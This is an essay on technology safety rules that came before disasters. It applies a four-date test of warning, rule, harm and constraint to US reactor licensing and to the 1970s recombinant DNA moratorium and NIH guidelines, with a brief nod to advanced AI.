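# When safety rules come before disaster: the conditions across technologies, and which of them advanced AI shares

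## What counts as a safety rule that came before disaster?

Safety rules for new technologies usually follow an accident. American drug law is a typical case. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a new sulfa drug, without testing it. The solvent was a toxic chemical related to antifreeze, and the elixir killed over 100 people, many of them children. A bill to replace the 1906 drug law had by then been in Congress for five years. The public outcry got it passed, according to *Part II*, a chapter of the US Food and Drug Administration's history of itself. On 25 June 1938 President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to prove a new drug safe before selling it.

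By contrast, the safety rules for recombinant DNA, genetic material that scientists have joined together from different sources, were not prompted by any known injury. On 23 June 1976 the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, released guidelines for experiments with it. They applied from that day to the agency's own laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes them as a response to worry among scientists and the public about potential hazards.

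Several other rules are reputed to have come before disaster, including reactor licensing, the quarantine of the Apollo astronauts, the controls on ozone-depleting chemicals and the bans on human cloning. The laws on advanced AI that governments have passed since 2023 may belong with them. Whether each rule did come before disaster depends largely on what counts as a rule and what counts as harm.

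### Rules and harms

A rule can take several legal forms, which differ mainly in whom they bind. A statute binds everyone in a jurisdiction, a treaty binds the states that join it, and a licence or funding condition binds those who hold the licence or accept the money. A professional guideline is not legally binding, though a scientist or firm that ignores it may lose standing. The same text can take two of these forms at once. Johnson reports that other federal agencies that funded recombinant DNA research adopted the NIH guidelines, and that most companies followed them voluntarily. The guidelines were therefore a funding condition for a university biologist with a federal grant, but closer to a professional guideline for a drug company.

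Harm means injury, death or serious environmental damage of the kind the rule addresses. The amount required is a matter of choice. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of events that changed policy on other technologies, grades harm as low if an event kills nobody, significant if it kills some people or badly damages the environment, and catastrophic if it kills most of the people it affects or leaves a large area uninhabitable.

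A near miss is an event that could have caused the feared harm but did little or none. The usual example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania in 1979. Some radioactive gas escaped, and AI Impacts lists the harm as too small to measure. Writers on AI often call such events "warning shots", but usage varies. Under the stricter definition in the AI Impacts catalogue, a warning shot has to be a global catastrophe, and an event that only raises concern is a "warning sign".

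A demonstrated hazard is a danger that has already injured people in another setting, though not yet through the new technology. Radiation was a demonstrated hazard by the time anyone built a civilian power reactor, because it had already injured people in the atomic bombings. A rule on a demonstrated hazard may still come before the new technology's first accident, but its makers had to imagine much less than if the hazard had never hurt anyone.

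An early rule, finally, is a safety rule in force before the harm it addresses has occurred.

### Why rules usually come late

The standard explanation comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that avoiding a technology's bad effects requires knowing about them while the technology can still be changed, which is seldom possible. While a technology is young, its makers can change it easily, but nobody knows what it will do. As Collingridge put it, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the effects are plain, other technologies depend on it, so changing it means changing many of them too.

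Collingridge's example, as described in Croy (1996), *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, was the motor car. In 1908 it would have been simple to change how people built and used cars, but no one could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Today everyone can see those effects, but the car is very hard to change. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* imagines a regulator who knows modern climate science and must decide whether to approve the first steam engine. That regulator could reasonably refuse, and would then have blocked the escape from scarcity that industrialisation brought. An official in the early 1800s could not have predicted either outcome, let alone estimated how likely they were. So an early rule can also be a serious mistake.

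Collingridge concluded that prediction was hopeless and that societies should prefer technologies whose errors come to light quickly and cost little to undo. He also advised keeping several technical options open. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, think the many people who cite him have neglected this part of his work. Croy has a good objection to Collingridge's advice. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and deciding how much to spend requires some idea of which mistakes are likely. Nobody in 1908 could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy thinks foresight is a matter of degree. The effects of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908, even though both were new.

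That seems right, and it makes the dilemma a tendency rather than a law. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that tests Collingridge against forty years of regulation, reaches much the same conclusion. A new machine often causes harm in a familiar way, such as through a known pollutant or poison, which regulators can study without understanding the machine. In the article's words, "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table". The hard cases are those in which the mechanism of harm is also new.

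However, knowing about a danger in time does not by itself produce a law. The political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) described three streams that flow through government more or less independently. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarizes them. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem that policymakers should address. In the policy stream, experts and analysts work out proposals, and the ones that do best are well thought out and practical. The politics stream contains elections, interest groups and the public mood. A law becomes possible when all three streams meet, which Kingdon called a policy window. These windows tend to be short, so advocates who start drafting a proposal only when one opens will probably miss it.

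The framework is a metaphor, and it explains past events more easily than it predicts new ones. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who work within it, concede in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that researchers have often applied its terms loosely. But it fits the 1938 drug law rather well. The proposal already existed, and *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) notes that its supporters and critics had settled most of their arguments by 1937. Roosevelt's election had made the politics more favorable. There were also already victims. To make its case, the FDA had exhibited legal products, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a radium tonic that slowly killed its users. Congress still did not act until one medicine killed more than a hundred people within a short time.

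Kingdon called a push of this sort a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, tightened the definition in 1997, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes it in full. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm, or reveals that harm is possible, and the harm falls or could fall on a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 met this definition and broke a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. School shootings also meet it, but in the United States they seldom lead to new policy. Birkland has since become more cautious about his theory. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he writes that an event may break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but is not guaranteed to change policy.

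Birkland's definition includes events that only reveal a possible harm, so a near miss can open a policy window without any deaths. If there has been no near miss either, something else must prompt the rule. Kingdon noted that a worsening statistic, such as a crime rate, can slowly persuade officials that they have a problem. But such a statistic measures harm that is already happening, so the makers of an early rule do not have one.

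### Four dates

A claim that a rule came first is a claim about the order of events, and one can check it with dates. There is a precedent in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of fourteen case studies from 2001. Its editors asked every contributor when the first credible scientific warning had appeared and when authorities had acted or failed to act. Nearly all of those hazards had already done their damage. For rules that may have come first, the useful dates are these four:

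1. **The warning.** The first time someone with relevant expertise publicly named the danger and gave a reason to believe in it.
2. **The rule.** The day its makers adopted it and, if later, the day it came into force.
3. **The harm.** The first occurrence of the kind of harm that the rule addresses.
4. **The constraint.** The first day on which the rule made anybody stop, change or ask permission for something they would otherwise have done.

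A rule counts as early only if it was in force before the harm occurred, even if it was written earlier.

Each of the four is a little less certain than a date makes it look. For example, deciding whether a warning is credible takes judgement. The European Environment Agency dates the first credible warning about chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, to 1974, but acknowledges that some would point to earlier clues. A rule may also come long after a warning. A British factory inspector described the injuries from asbestos dust in 1898, a hundred years before her government decided to ban the last common type.

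A rule can be adopted years before it binds anyone. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) records that states adopted a treaty protocol against these weapons on 13 October 1995. It came into force on 30 July 1998, the date of the Red Cross announcement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). An army that fielded such a weapon in 1997 would not have violated the protocol. The NIH guidelines applied without such a delay, at least to the people the agency funded.

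If the harm never happens, its date stays blank. The rule may have worked, or it may have been a false alarm, meaning a precaution against a danger that later proves absent or negligible. The danger may also have been real and everyone was lucky. *Social Control of Technological Risks* leaves open that last possibility for the early recombinant DNA experiments. Deciding between these explanations requires separate evidence about the danger itself, since the four dates are not enough.

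An invented technology shows how the test works. Suppose a company develops a bedside lamp whose pulses of light put people to sleep.

- In 1996, before the lamp exists, flashing stage lights cause a fatal seizure at a concert.
- In 2001 a neurologist publishes a calculation that the lamp could do the same.
- In 2003 a volunteer in the company's laboratory has a seizure and recovers within the hour.
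- In 2004 parliament passes a licensing act. It comes into force in 2005, but the company, which is the only maker, has until 2008 to comply and changes nothing before then.
- In 2006 a man dies in his bedroom under one of the lamps.
- In 2010 a faulty batch kills forty people.

The warning dates from 2001, the rule from 2004 and the constraint from 2008. The date of the harm depends on how harm is defined, so the definition also determines whether the rule came first.

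| What counts as the harm | First occurrence | Verdict on the act |
|---|---|---|
| A death from flashing light in any setting | 1996 | Late |
| Any injury from the lamp | 2003 | Late |
| A death from the lamp | 2006 | Early on paper only |
| A disaster with many deaths | 2010 | Early |

An admirer of the act will cite the forty deaths and a critic will cite the volunteer, and both will have their dates right. They will also disagree about how to classify the other events. For someone concerned about deaths from the lamp, the laboratory seizure is a near miss and the concert shows a demonstrated hazard. The fairest approach is probably to judge the rule by the harm its makers named when they wrote it, and to settle on that harm before looking at the dates. Otherwise it is too easy to pick the definition that gives the verdict one wanted.

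### What might take the place of a disaster

If a disaster is what normally gets a rule written, an early rule needs some other explanation. Three conditions are the obvious candidates.

One is a vivid scientific warning. Respected researchers describe a specific, frightening outcome in terms that officials and the public can picture, and their description draws attention to the danger much as a disaster or other focusing event would.

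Another condition is that few actors carry out the activity. A handful of laboratories, firms or states can agree on a restriction, and an outsider can check whether they keep to it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* says that nuclear power has a better safety record than its critics of the 1970s expected partly because the danger is concentrated in a fairly small number of plants, run by technically competent organisations.

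The remaining candidate is that the rule requires the people it binds to give up little money, time or benefit, often because a substitute product or method gives them most of the same benefit without the hazard. How much they must give up matters so much because, as the European Environment Agency points out, the burdens of prevention are usually tangible, come soon and fall on clearly identified people, whereas the harms of doing nothing are vaguer, more widely spread and later.

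A fourth condition to examine is whether a point of control already exists when the warning comes. This is a licence, a grant, a scarce input or some similar means through which a few officials can reach nearly everyone who carries out the activity. Publicly funded science has one built in, since the agency that pays for an experiment can attach terms to the money or impose a moratorium, a temporary halt. Having few actors is neither necessary nor sufficient for a point of control, because thousands of biologists may depend on one funding agency, while three companies in three countries may answer to no common authority.

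## Did reactor licensing come before reactor accidents?

For nuclear power, a point of control existed before the industry did. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the United States government the only lawful owner of reactors and of the uranium and plutonium that fuelled them. It also created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), to run the programme. Congress mostly had weapons in mind. Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom* (1984), the fullest history of these years, describes electricity as a secondary aim that the AEC put off until bomb production was secure. Both historians worked for the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), though they state that it put no restrictions on their research or conclusions.

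Until 1954, there were no private reactors to regulate. But the AEC was building its own and had to decide how safe they needed to be and how far from people to put them.

### Accidents on paper

In June 1947 the AEC set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee of outside experts under the physicist Edward Teller. Teller thought reactor builders could not learn about safety from accidents, as other industries had. He argued that a mistake in making a car might kill ten people, but a reactor that released its radioactive contents in the wrong place could endanger a city. In his words, "the trials had to be on paper because actual errors could be catastrophic".

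The committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and add equipment that would prevent it. If its members could think of a worse plausible accident, they sent the analysis back as inadequate. The first engineer on the committee objected that safeguards should rest on experience, and resigned after one meeting. There was hardly any experience yet, which is the problem Collingridge's dilemma describes. From 1951 the AEC required a written hazards report on every planned reactor, usually before it decided whether to build on a site. The report had to cover the reactor's known dangers, the likely release if something failed, the local weather, water and earthquakes, and the number of people living nearby.

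The AEC's limits on everyday radiation exposure followed injuries to workers, as safety rules usually do. Early X-ray workers had suffered burns, and in the 1920s doctors reported illness and death among workers who painted watch dials with radium and licked their brushes to a point. An American advisory committee recommended a maximum daily dose in 1934, and the AEC later wrote the limits of that committee's successor into its regulations. Only the AEC's rules on reactor accidents may have come before the harm they were meant to prevent.

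### From distance to containment

The simplest protection was empty land. The committee's siting rule of 1950 is usually quoted as

R = 0.01 √P

where R is the radius, in miles, of the zone around the reactor in which nobody may live, and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A test reactor of 60 megawatts (60,000 kilowatts) needs a radius of 0.01 × 245, or about 2.4 miles. A modern power plant that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat needs 0.01 × 1,732, or about 17 miles.

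The radius grows slowly with power, but the area grows in proportion to power, at roughly 200 acres per megawatt. The test reactor needs 19 square miles and the power plant about 940, nearly the land area of Rhode Island. The government could find that much space in the Idaho desert, but an electricity company could not buy that much land and wanted its plant near its customers anyway.

General Electric had already tried an alternative in the early 1950s, when it enclosed a prototype submarine reactor at West Milton, New York, in a steel sphere 225 feet across. Such a containment building is meant to hold whatever escapes from the reactor. The idea spread, according to an early siting paper in the NRC's files, because adequate exclusion distances for power reactors "are not feasible". The paper also acknowledges that engineered features are not strictly equivalent to distance. Distance gives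 people time to get away even if all the equipment fails.

The rules still took distance into account. A later draft in the NRC's files starts from a "maximum credible accident" and considers its effects on three areas: the operator's own land, a surrounding zone that residents could leave in time, and the nearest large population, which nobody could realistically evacuate. But the calculation now gave credit for engineering, so the choice of the worst credible accident mattered a great deal. In 1966 reviewers realised that the molten core of one of the new, larger plants might burn through its vessel and then breach the containment. The physicist Alvin Weinberg recalled that experts had until then counted on containment to hold in every case.

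### The two-step licence

By 1954 companies wanted to build reactors, and politicians feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop commercial nuclear power first. A new Atomic Energy Act, which President Eisenhower signed on 30 August, let private firms own reactors if the Atomic Energy Commission licensed them. Firms had previously been forbidden to own reactors, so the new law loosened the rules and didn't require anyone to give up something they were already doing.

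The committee lawyer who drafted the licensing provisions took them almost word for word from the Federal Communications Act of 1934. The resulting procedure has two steps:

1. **Construction permit.** The company submits a hazards report. The AEC's staff and the safeguards committee review it separately, and the commissioners decide whether building may start.
2. **Operating licence.** When the plant is finished, usually years later, the company submits a final hazards report. The same bodies review it before the company may load fuel and run the reactor.

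The act repeatedly refers to "the health and safety of the public", but Mazuzan and Walker found little discussion in Congress of what the dangers were. Legislators left that question to the AEC, whose staff wrote the main regulations in 1955 and early 1956. The regulations had to be vague because nearly every proposed reactor had a new design, and AEC officials admitted they had no rules of thumb for judging one. An applicant had to give "reasonable assurance" of safety but could get a conditional permit while some technical questions were still open.

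General Electric received the first operating licence for a private reactor in August 1957, for an experimental plant at Vallecitos in California. Shippingport in Pennsylvania, the country's first large nuclear power station, didn't need a licence because the AEC owned the reactor, but the safeguards committee still reviewed it. In a letter written a month before the reactor started, the committee's chairman judged the risk to the public "acceptably low" but stressed that this depended on competent operators as well as on the equipment (McCullough, 1957, *Pressurized Water Reactor*).

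### What the worst accident would cost

Private ownership of reactors raised the question of who would pay for a disaster. Insurance executives studied the AEC's records and concluded in June 1955 that a reactor catastrophe, though unlikely, would be more serious than anything known in industry. By pooling their resources, insurers could offer about $60 million of cover per plant, four times the most they had provided to any other industry. The electricity companies considered that too little. The president of Consolidated Edison, which was planning a plant near New York City, said he would build it but not fuel it until someone solved the insurance problem.

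Congressman Melvin Price and Senator Clinton Anderson proposed that the government pay up to $500 million in damages beyond what private insurance covered, and that the industry have no liability above that total. A congressional aide had suggested the $500 million figure, which nobody had calculated, because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars. Congressman Chet Holifield objected that the bill would encourage companies to take undue risks with public safety, and pointed out that hard-headed insurers had refused to cover the plants in full.

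Congress ran out of time to pass the bill in 1956. While it was pending, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for a proper estimate of the damage a reactor accident could do, and Brookhaven National Laboratory produced it in March 1957 in a study called WASH-740. The hypothetical reactor produced 500 megawatts of heat and stood about 30 miles from a large city. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the worst case: the reactor suddenly loses its coolant, then the emergency cooling and the containment both fail, and half of the radioactive products escape and are carried by the weather towards people. Brookhaven estimated that a major accident might hurt nobody or, at worst, cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage.

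The study could not give a calculated probability for the accident, so the AEC polled experts, who guessed around one in a million per reactor per year. The agency admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of the probability. Multiplying 3,400 deaths by that guess gives a reassuringly small number, but the reassurance depends entirely on the guess.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act a few months later, and Eisenhower signed it in September 1957. WASH-740 had made a strong case that private insurance was inadequate, but it had also made the bill's own limit look inadequate. Congress kept the limit at $560 million, which would have covered 8% of the worst-case damage and left victims dependent on a later Congress for the rest.

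### The reactor near Detroit

The first hard test of the licensing system began in January 1956, when the Power Reactor Development Company, a consortium led by the head of Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces at least as much nuclear fuel as it uses. Its coolant would be liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. The site was 900 acres on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo and seven miles from Monroe, a city of 20,000. Under the 1950 formula, a plant of that size would have needed an empty zone with a radius of about six miles. The company's land had the same area as a circle with a radius of two-thirds of a mile.

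The application came just after an accident at EBR-I, a small experimental breeder reactor in Idaho. On 29 November 1955, scientists there were running a test that they knew might damage the reactor. The operator misunderstood an order and used the slower of two ways to shut it down, and within two seconds part of the core had melted. No one was hurt, but the cause was not yet clear, and the safeguards committee could not rule out the same instability in the much larger Detroit reactor. It wrote to the AEC in June 1956 that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the plant could run on that site without danger to the public. It doubted that the missing information would arrive before the planned opening date. Its chairman noted that the proposal went further beyond existing knowledge than the proposal for any other industrial reactor of similar power.

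The AEC issued a conditional construction permit in August anyway. It reasoned that building a reactor hurts nobody and that the company would have to settle the safety questions before operating it. The agency also declined to publish the committee's letter, although one of its commissioners had already told Congress about the committee's doubts. Senator Anderson was furious, and three trade unions, including the United Auto Workers, challenged the permit.

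Congress responded with amendments in the Price-Anderson Act. They made the safeguards committee permanent by law and required it to review every application for a power reactor. They also required the AEC to publish the committee's reports and hold a public hearing on each application. The licensing rules became stricter because of a scandal about secrecy, without any injury at a licensed plant.

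The unions were less successful. An appeals court ruled the permit illegal in 1960, but the Supreme Court restored it in June 1961 by seven votes to two, holding that the AEC could leave its final safety finding until the operating licence. The two dissenters argued that once a company has spent millions on a plant, the momentum is on its side. The main weakness of a two-step licence seems to be that refusal has become very expensive by the second step, which is the one that protects the public. The reactor started up in 1963, and part of its core melted in 1966.

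### Which accident should count?

The first warning came from inside the government, where Teller's committee was discussing reactor disasters from 1947, largely in private. The public could hear about the danger by 1954 at the latest, when a General Electric manager asked Congress to prepare for a nuclear catastrophe. The licensing rule dates from August 1954, and the main regulations followed over the next year and a half. It first constrained electricity companies in 1955, when they applied for permission to build reactors. If the AEC's internal reviews count as a rule, then both the rule and its first use as a constraint date from 1947.

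As for the harm, there are several candidates.

| Date | Place | What happened | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1945 and May 1946 | Los Alamos, New Mexico | Experiments with bomb cores set off brief chain reactions | Two researchers died |
| December 1952 | Chalk River, Canada | Core of a research reactor partly melted | No deaths |
| November 1955 | EBR-I, Idaho | Core of an experimental breeder partly melted | None |
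| October 1957 | Windscale, England | Fire in a reactor that made plutonium for bombs spread radioactive iodine over farmland | No immediate deaths; later estimates run to a couple of hundred cancers |
| January 1961 | SL-1, Idaho | An Army prototype exploded after an operator pulled a control rod out too far | Three operators died |

All the rules came after the first deaths from an uncontrolled chain reaction, at Los Alamos, but those accidents did not involve a reactor and are better seen as evidence that the hazard had been demonstrated. Teller's committee came five years before the first damage to a reactor core, at Chalk River, and the 1954 act came two years after it. Mazuzan and Walker's account of the act does not suggest that Chalk River prompted it. The committee and the act both came before the first deaths in an American reactor.

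The makers of these rules said clearly that they feared a large release of radioactivity from a reactor into a populated area. The first accident that came close was at Windscale, in Britain, and the American licensing system was already running by then. Britain had no comparable system for Windscale, whose government owners supervised themselves. American reactor licensing was therefore an early rule, judged by the harm its makers named.

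Reactor licensing was also an easier case for early rules than it first appears, because people already knew that radiation kills and private firms were asking to enter the industry. The accidents in the table are weak evidence of how well licensing worked, since all the reactors belonged to governments and none needed an AEC licence. They are better evidence about the AEC's internal review of its own reactors, which did not prevent the deaths at SL-1. Fuel first melted in a licensed reactor in April 1960, at a Westinghouse test reactor in Pennsylvania, and nobody was hurt.

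### The promoter as regulator

The 1954 act told the AEC both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate it. Critics have long argued that an agency with both jobs could not be a serious regulator, and a good deal of evidence supports them. One commissioner, Willard Libby, feared in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Harold Price, the lawyer in charge of writing the rules, dropped detailed requirements for guarding and accounting for nuclear fuel. He argued that companies would look after the fuel out of self-interest because it was worth more than gold. The AEC kept its staff's safety analyses internal and met with companies in private, so outsiders seldom had enough information to object before it issued a permit.

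In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update to WASH-740, and the new damage estimates were worse because reactors had grown larger. A contractor also estimated the probability of a major accident, but with very limited data it could conclude only that the rate was no higher than one in 500 years of reactor operation. With a thousand reactors, that could mean two accidents a year. Wellock records that the AEC's staff thought the probability estimates useless and that the agency did not publish the update.

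On the other hand, there were few reactor experts in the 1950s, and two agencies would have competed for them. A separate regulator would also have answered to the same Congress, which wanted light regulation and quick results. But Congress was sometimes stricter than the AEC, and insisted on licences for reactor operators over the agency's objections. The AEC also had a selfish reason for caution, because everyone involved understood that one serious accident could end the industry. Insurers, who had their own money at stake, wanted strict safety standards to remain a condition of any licence.

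The critics are probably right about how strict the rules were and how much the public was told, but their objection does less to weaken the claim that the rules came early. The AEC wrote them when it did partly because it wanted to promote nuclear power, and no company could build a reactor until there was a procedure for licensing one. Congress did not separate promotion from regulation until 1974, five years before Three Mile Island.

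## Why did biologists restrict recombinant DNA before anyone was hurt?

Biologists restricted recombinant DNA before anybody had made the organisms they feared, whereas radiation had killed people before anyone licensed a reactor. Scientists make recombinant DNA by using enzymes to cut DNA from two sources and join the pieces. They then put the combined molecule into a living cell, usually a bacterium, which copies the new genes every time it divides.

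The experiments usually used *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium biologists had studied for decades. Strains of *E. coli* also live in the human gut, where they can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. Biologists feared that a laboratory worker would swallow *E. coli* carrying genes from a tumour virus or genes for a toxin, and that the bacteria or their new genes would then spread to other people. Time's *Doomsday* described the danger as "a slow-ticking cancer time bomb in the human gut".

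Biologists already knew part of the danger, because microbes had killed researchers who studied them. The NIH had dedicated a laboratory building to several of the dead. But nobody had seen a scientist make a harmless microbe dangerous by adding genes to it.

### The experiment Paul Berg put off

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He hoped the virus would carry the genes into animal cells, and his group also planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*. That June his graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg on 28 June to object. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald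 Fredrickson had a stake in this history, since he later issued the guidelines on recombinant DNA research as NIH director.

Berg asked other scientists what they thought. At a summer school in Sicily, he and about eighty others argued until midnight about the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts. That autumn he postponed putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. His group made the DNA in 1972 but never put it into bacteria. The first constraint on this research was therefore one scientist's decision, made after a colleague phoned him.

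In January 1973 Berg and Pollack gathered about 100 scientists at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss tumour viruses. The scientists found no evidence that any virus then under study had caused a human cancer. Millions of people had received early polio vaccines contaminated with SV40, and they showed no sign of unusual cancer rates. Some participants left less worried.

Then the technique became much easier. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanley Cohen of Stanford found that a single enzyme could cut plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA, into pieces that joined readily. They combined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics and put the result into *E. coli*. Scientists began calling Berg to ask for materials. When he asked whether they had considered the dangers of their plans, he often found that they hadn't,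 according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

### From a letter to a moratorium

Boyer described the results at a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973. Two researchers there asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, the scientists still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to investigate the hazards. They also voted to publish the request, which appeared as a letter in *Science* that September. That is probably the best date for the first public warning.

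The Academy gave the task to Berg, who met six colleagues for a day in April 1974. Their open letter came out in July with eleven signatures, including those of Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

1. Making plasmids that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or new toxin genes.
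2. Joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA, which might make cancer or other diseases more common.

The signatories admitted they were responding to "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year.

Nobody could enforce this moratorium, but *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that scientists universally kept to it. It probably helped that the people asking for the pause were leaders of the field who were stopping their own work. David Baltimore, one of the signatories, set aside experiments on polio. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, who had not signed, gave up experiments he had already begun. The pause also had a natural end in the meeting, which was only seven months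 away.

### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause and on what terms. Watson had changed his mind and wanted to resume without detailed restrictions. By contrast, a working group on plasmids had written a long scheme of precautions. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, asked its members which of them had handled bacteria that cause epidemics. They admitted that they had too little experience.

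The British biologist Sydney Brenner did the most to break the deadlock. He argued for designing bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside a laboratory, so that safety would not depend only on walls and airlocks. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained how a court might treat a scientist whose experiment had injured someone. The organisers then stayed up to draft a statement. The next day only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen.

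The agreement, published as *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), rested on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk. Precautions would start high and change as evidence came in. The organisers sorted experiments into four levels of risk and advised against a few altogether, such as cloning toxin genes. The NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules.

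### How the guidelines worked

The committee spent over a year turning these principles into detailed rules. Most people who wrote in to criticise one draft thought it was too lax. The final guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar statement. Singer (1977) explained in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that every permitted experiment needed both a physical and a biological level of containment, so that if one failed, the other would back it up.

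The physical levels concerned the laboratory:

- **P1** was an ordinary laboratory with open benches and standard good practice.
- **P2** added limits on who could enter during experiments, and safety cabinets for work that threw up a lot of fine spray.
- **P3** required a laboratory separated from public areas, with air flowing inwards and all work in open vessels done inside cabinets.
- **P4** required a separate building or a sealed area with airlocks, showers, and treatment of all air and waste before they left.

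The biological levels concerned the bacterium and the plasmid or virus that carried new genes into it. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain, K-12, with ordinary carriers. EK2 meant genetically weakened versions that laboratory tests had shown would almost never survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required animal tests to confirm this.

The required levels depended mainly on where the new DNA came from. DNA from close relatives of humans called for more caution, because it was more likely to work in a human body or to contain a hidden virus that could infect people. These are the levels for some typical experiments in *E. coli*, using unpurified DNA except in the case of viruses:

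| Source of the new DNA | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Harmless plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Monkeys and other primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| Permitted animal viruses | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

Whatever the level of containment, the guidelines barred researchers from cloning the genes for botulinum toxin or snake venom, using DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, or deliberately releasing a recombinant organism into the environment.

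Suppose Berg had wanted to go back to his plan of putting SV40 genes into *E. coli* in January 1977. He would have worked through the guidelines like this:

1. **Check that it is allowed.** The ban covered tumour viruses that the National Cancer Institute rated as moderate risk. The institute rated SV40 as low risk, so the experiment could go ahead.
2. **Find the level.** SV40 is an animal virus, which means P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3.
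3. **See what exists.** The NIH had not yet certified any EK3 bacteria. Berg would have needed a P4 laboratory, of which there were very few, and one of the handful of certified EK2 combinations.
4. **Get approval.** He would have described the hazards and precautions in his grant application. A committee at Stanford would have certified the facilities, and NIH reviewers would have checked his judgement.
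5. **Move down later.** Once he had isolated the bacteria he wanted and shown that they carried no harmful viral genes, he could have continued at P3 and EK2.

The Asilomar statement would have let him start in a moderate-risk laboratory, roughly equivalent to P3, with a weakened host. The NIH had raised the standard by one level, at least for this experiment.

### Who had to comply

The NIH used its funding to enforce the guidelines. It sent the guidelines to about 25,000 grantees and contractors, who could lose their funding if they broke the rules.

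The NIH enforced its guidelines by threatening to withdraw grants, so even with other federal agencies applying the same rules, they did not bind companies or anyone else working with private money. The Commerce Department, which was then speeding up patents on recombinant DNA, stated in *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* that the guidelines had no legal effect on private research. Two environmental organisations, NRDC and EDF, petitioned for regulations that would cover everyone, including private corporations.

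For federally funded biologists, though, the rule came early. The public warning came in 1973, voluntary restrictions in 1974 and the final guidelines in 1976. The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) reported that no one knew of any hazardous agent created by the technique. That does not settle whether the danger was real.

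### Cambridge and Congress

The scientists had hoped that regulating themselves would keep politicians out, but on the day the NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a new containment laboratory. The mayor, Al Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting Harvard, had warned the press about incurable diseases and monsters. Residents packed the room, and the hearing lasted until one in the morning.

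Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month moratorium and set up a review board of Cambridge residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board visited laboratories, staged a debate between Nobel laureates and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. It then recommended, in effect, that Cambridge write the NIH guidelines into local law, and the city did. This is fairly good evidence that ordinary citizens could handle the subject. A city law also reaches further than a condition on federal grants, because it applies to companies that use their own money.

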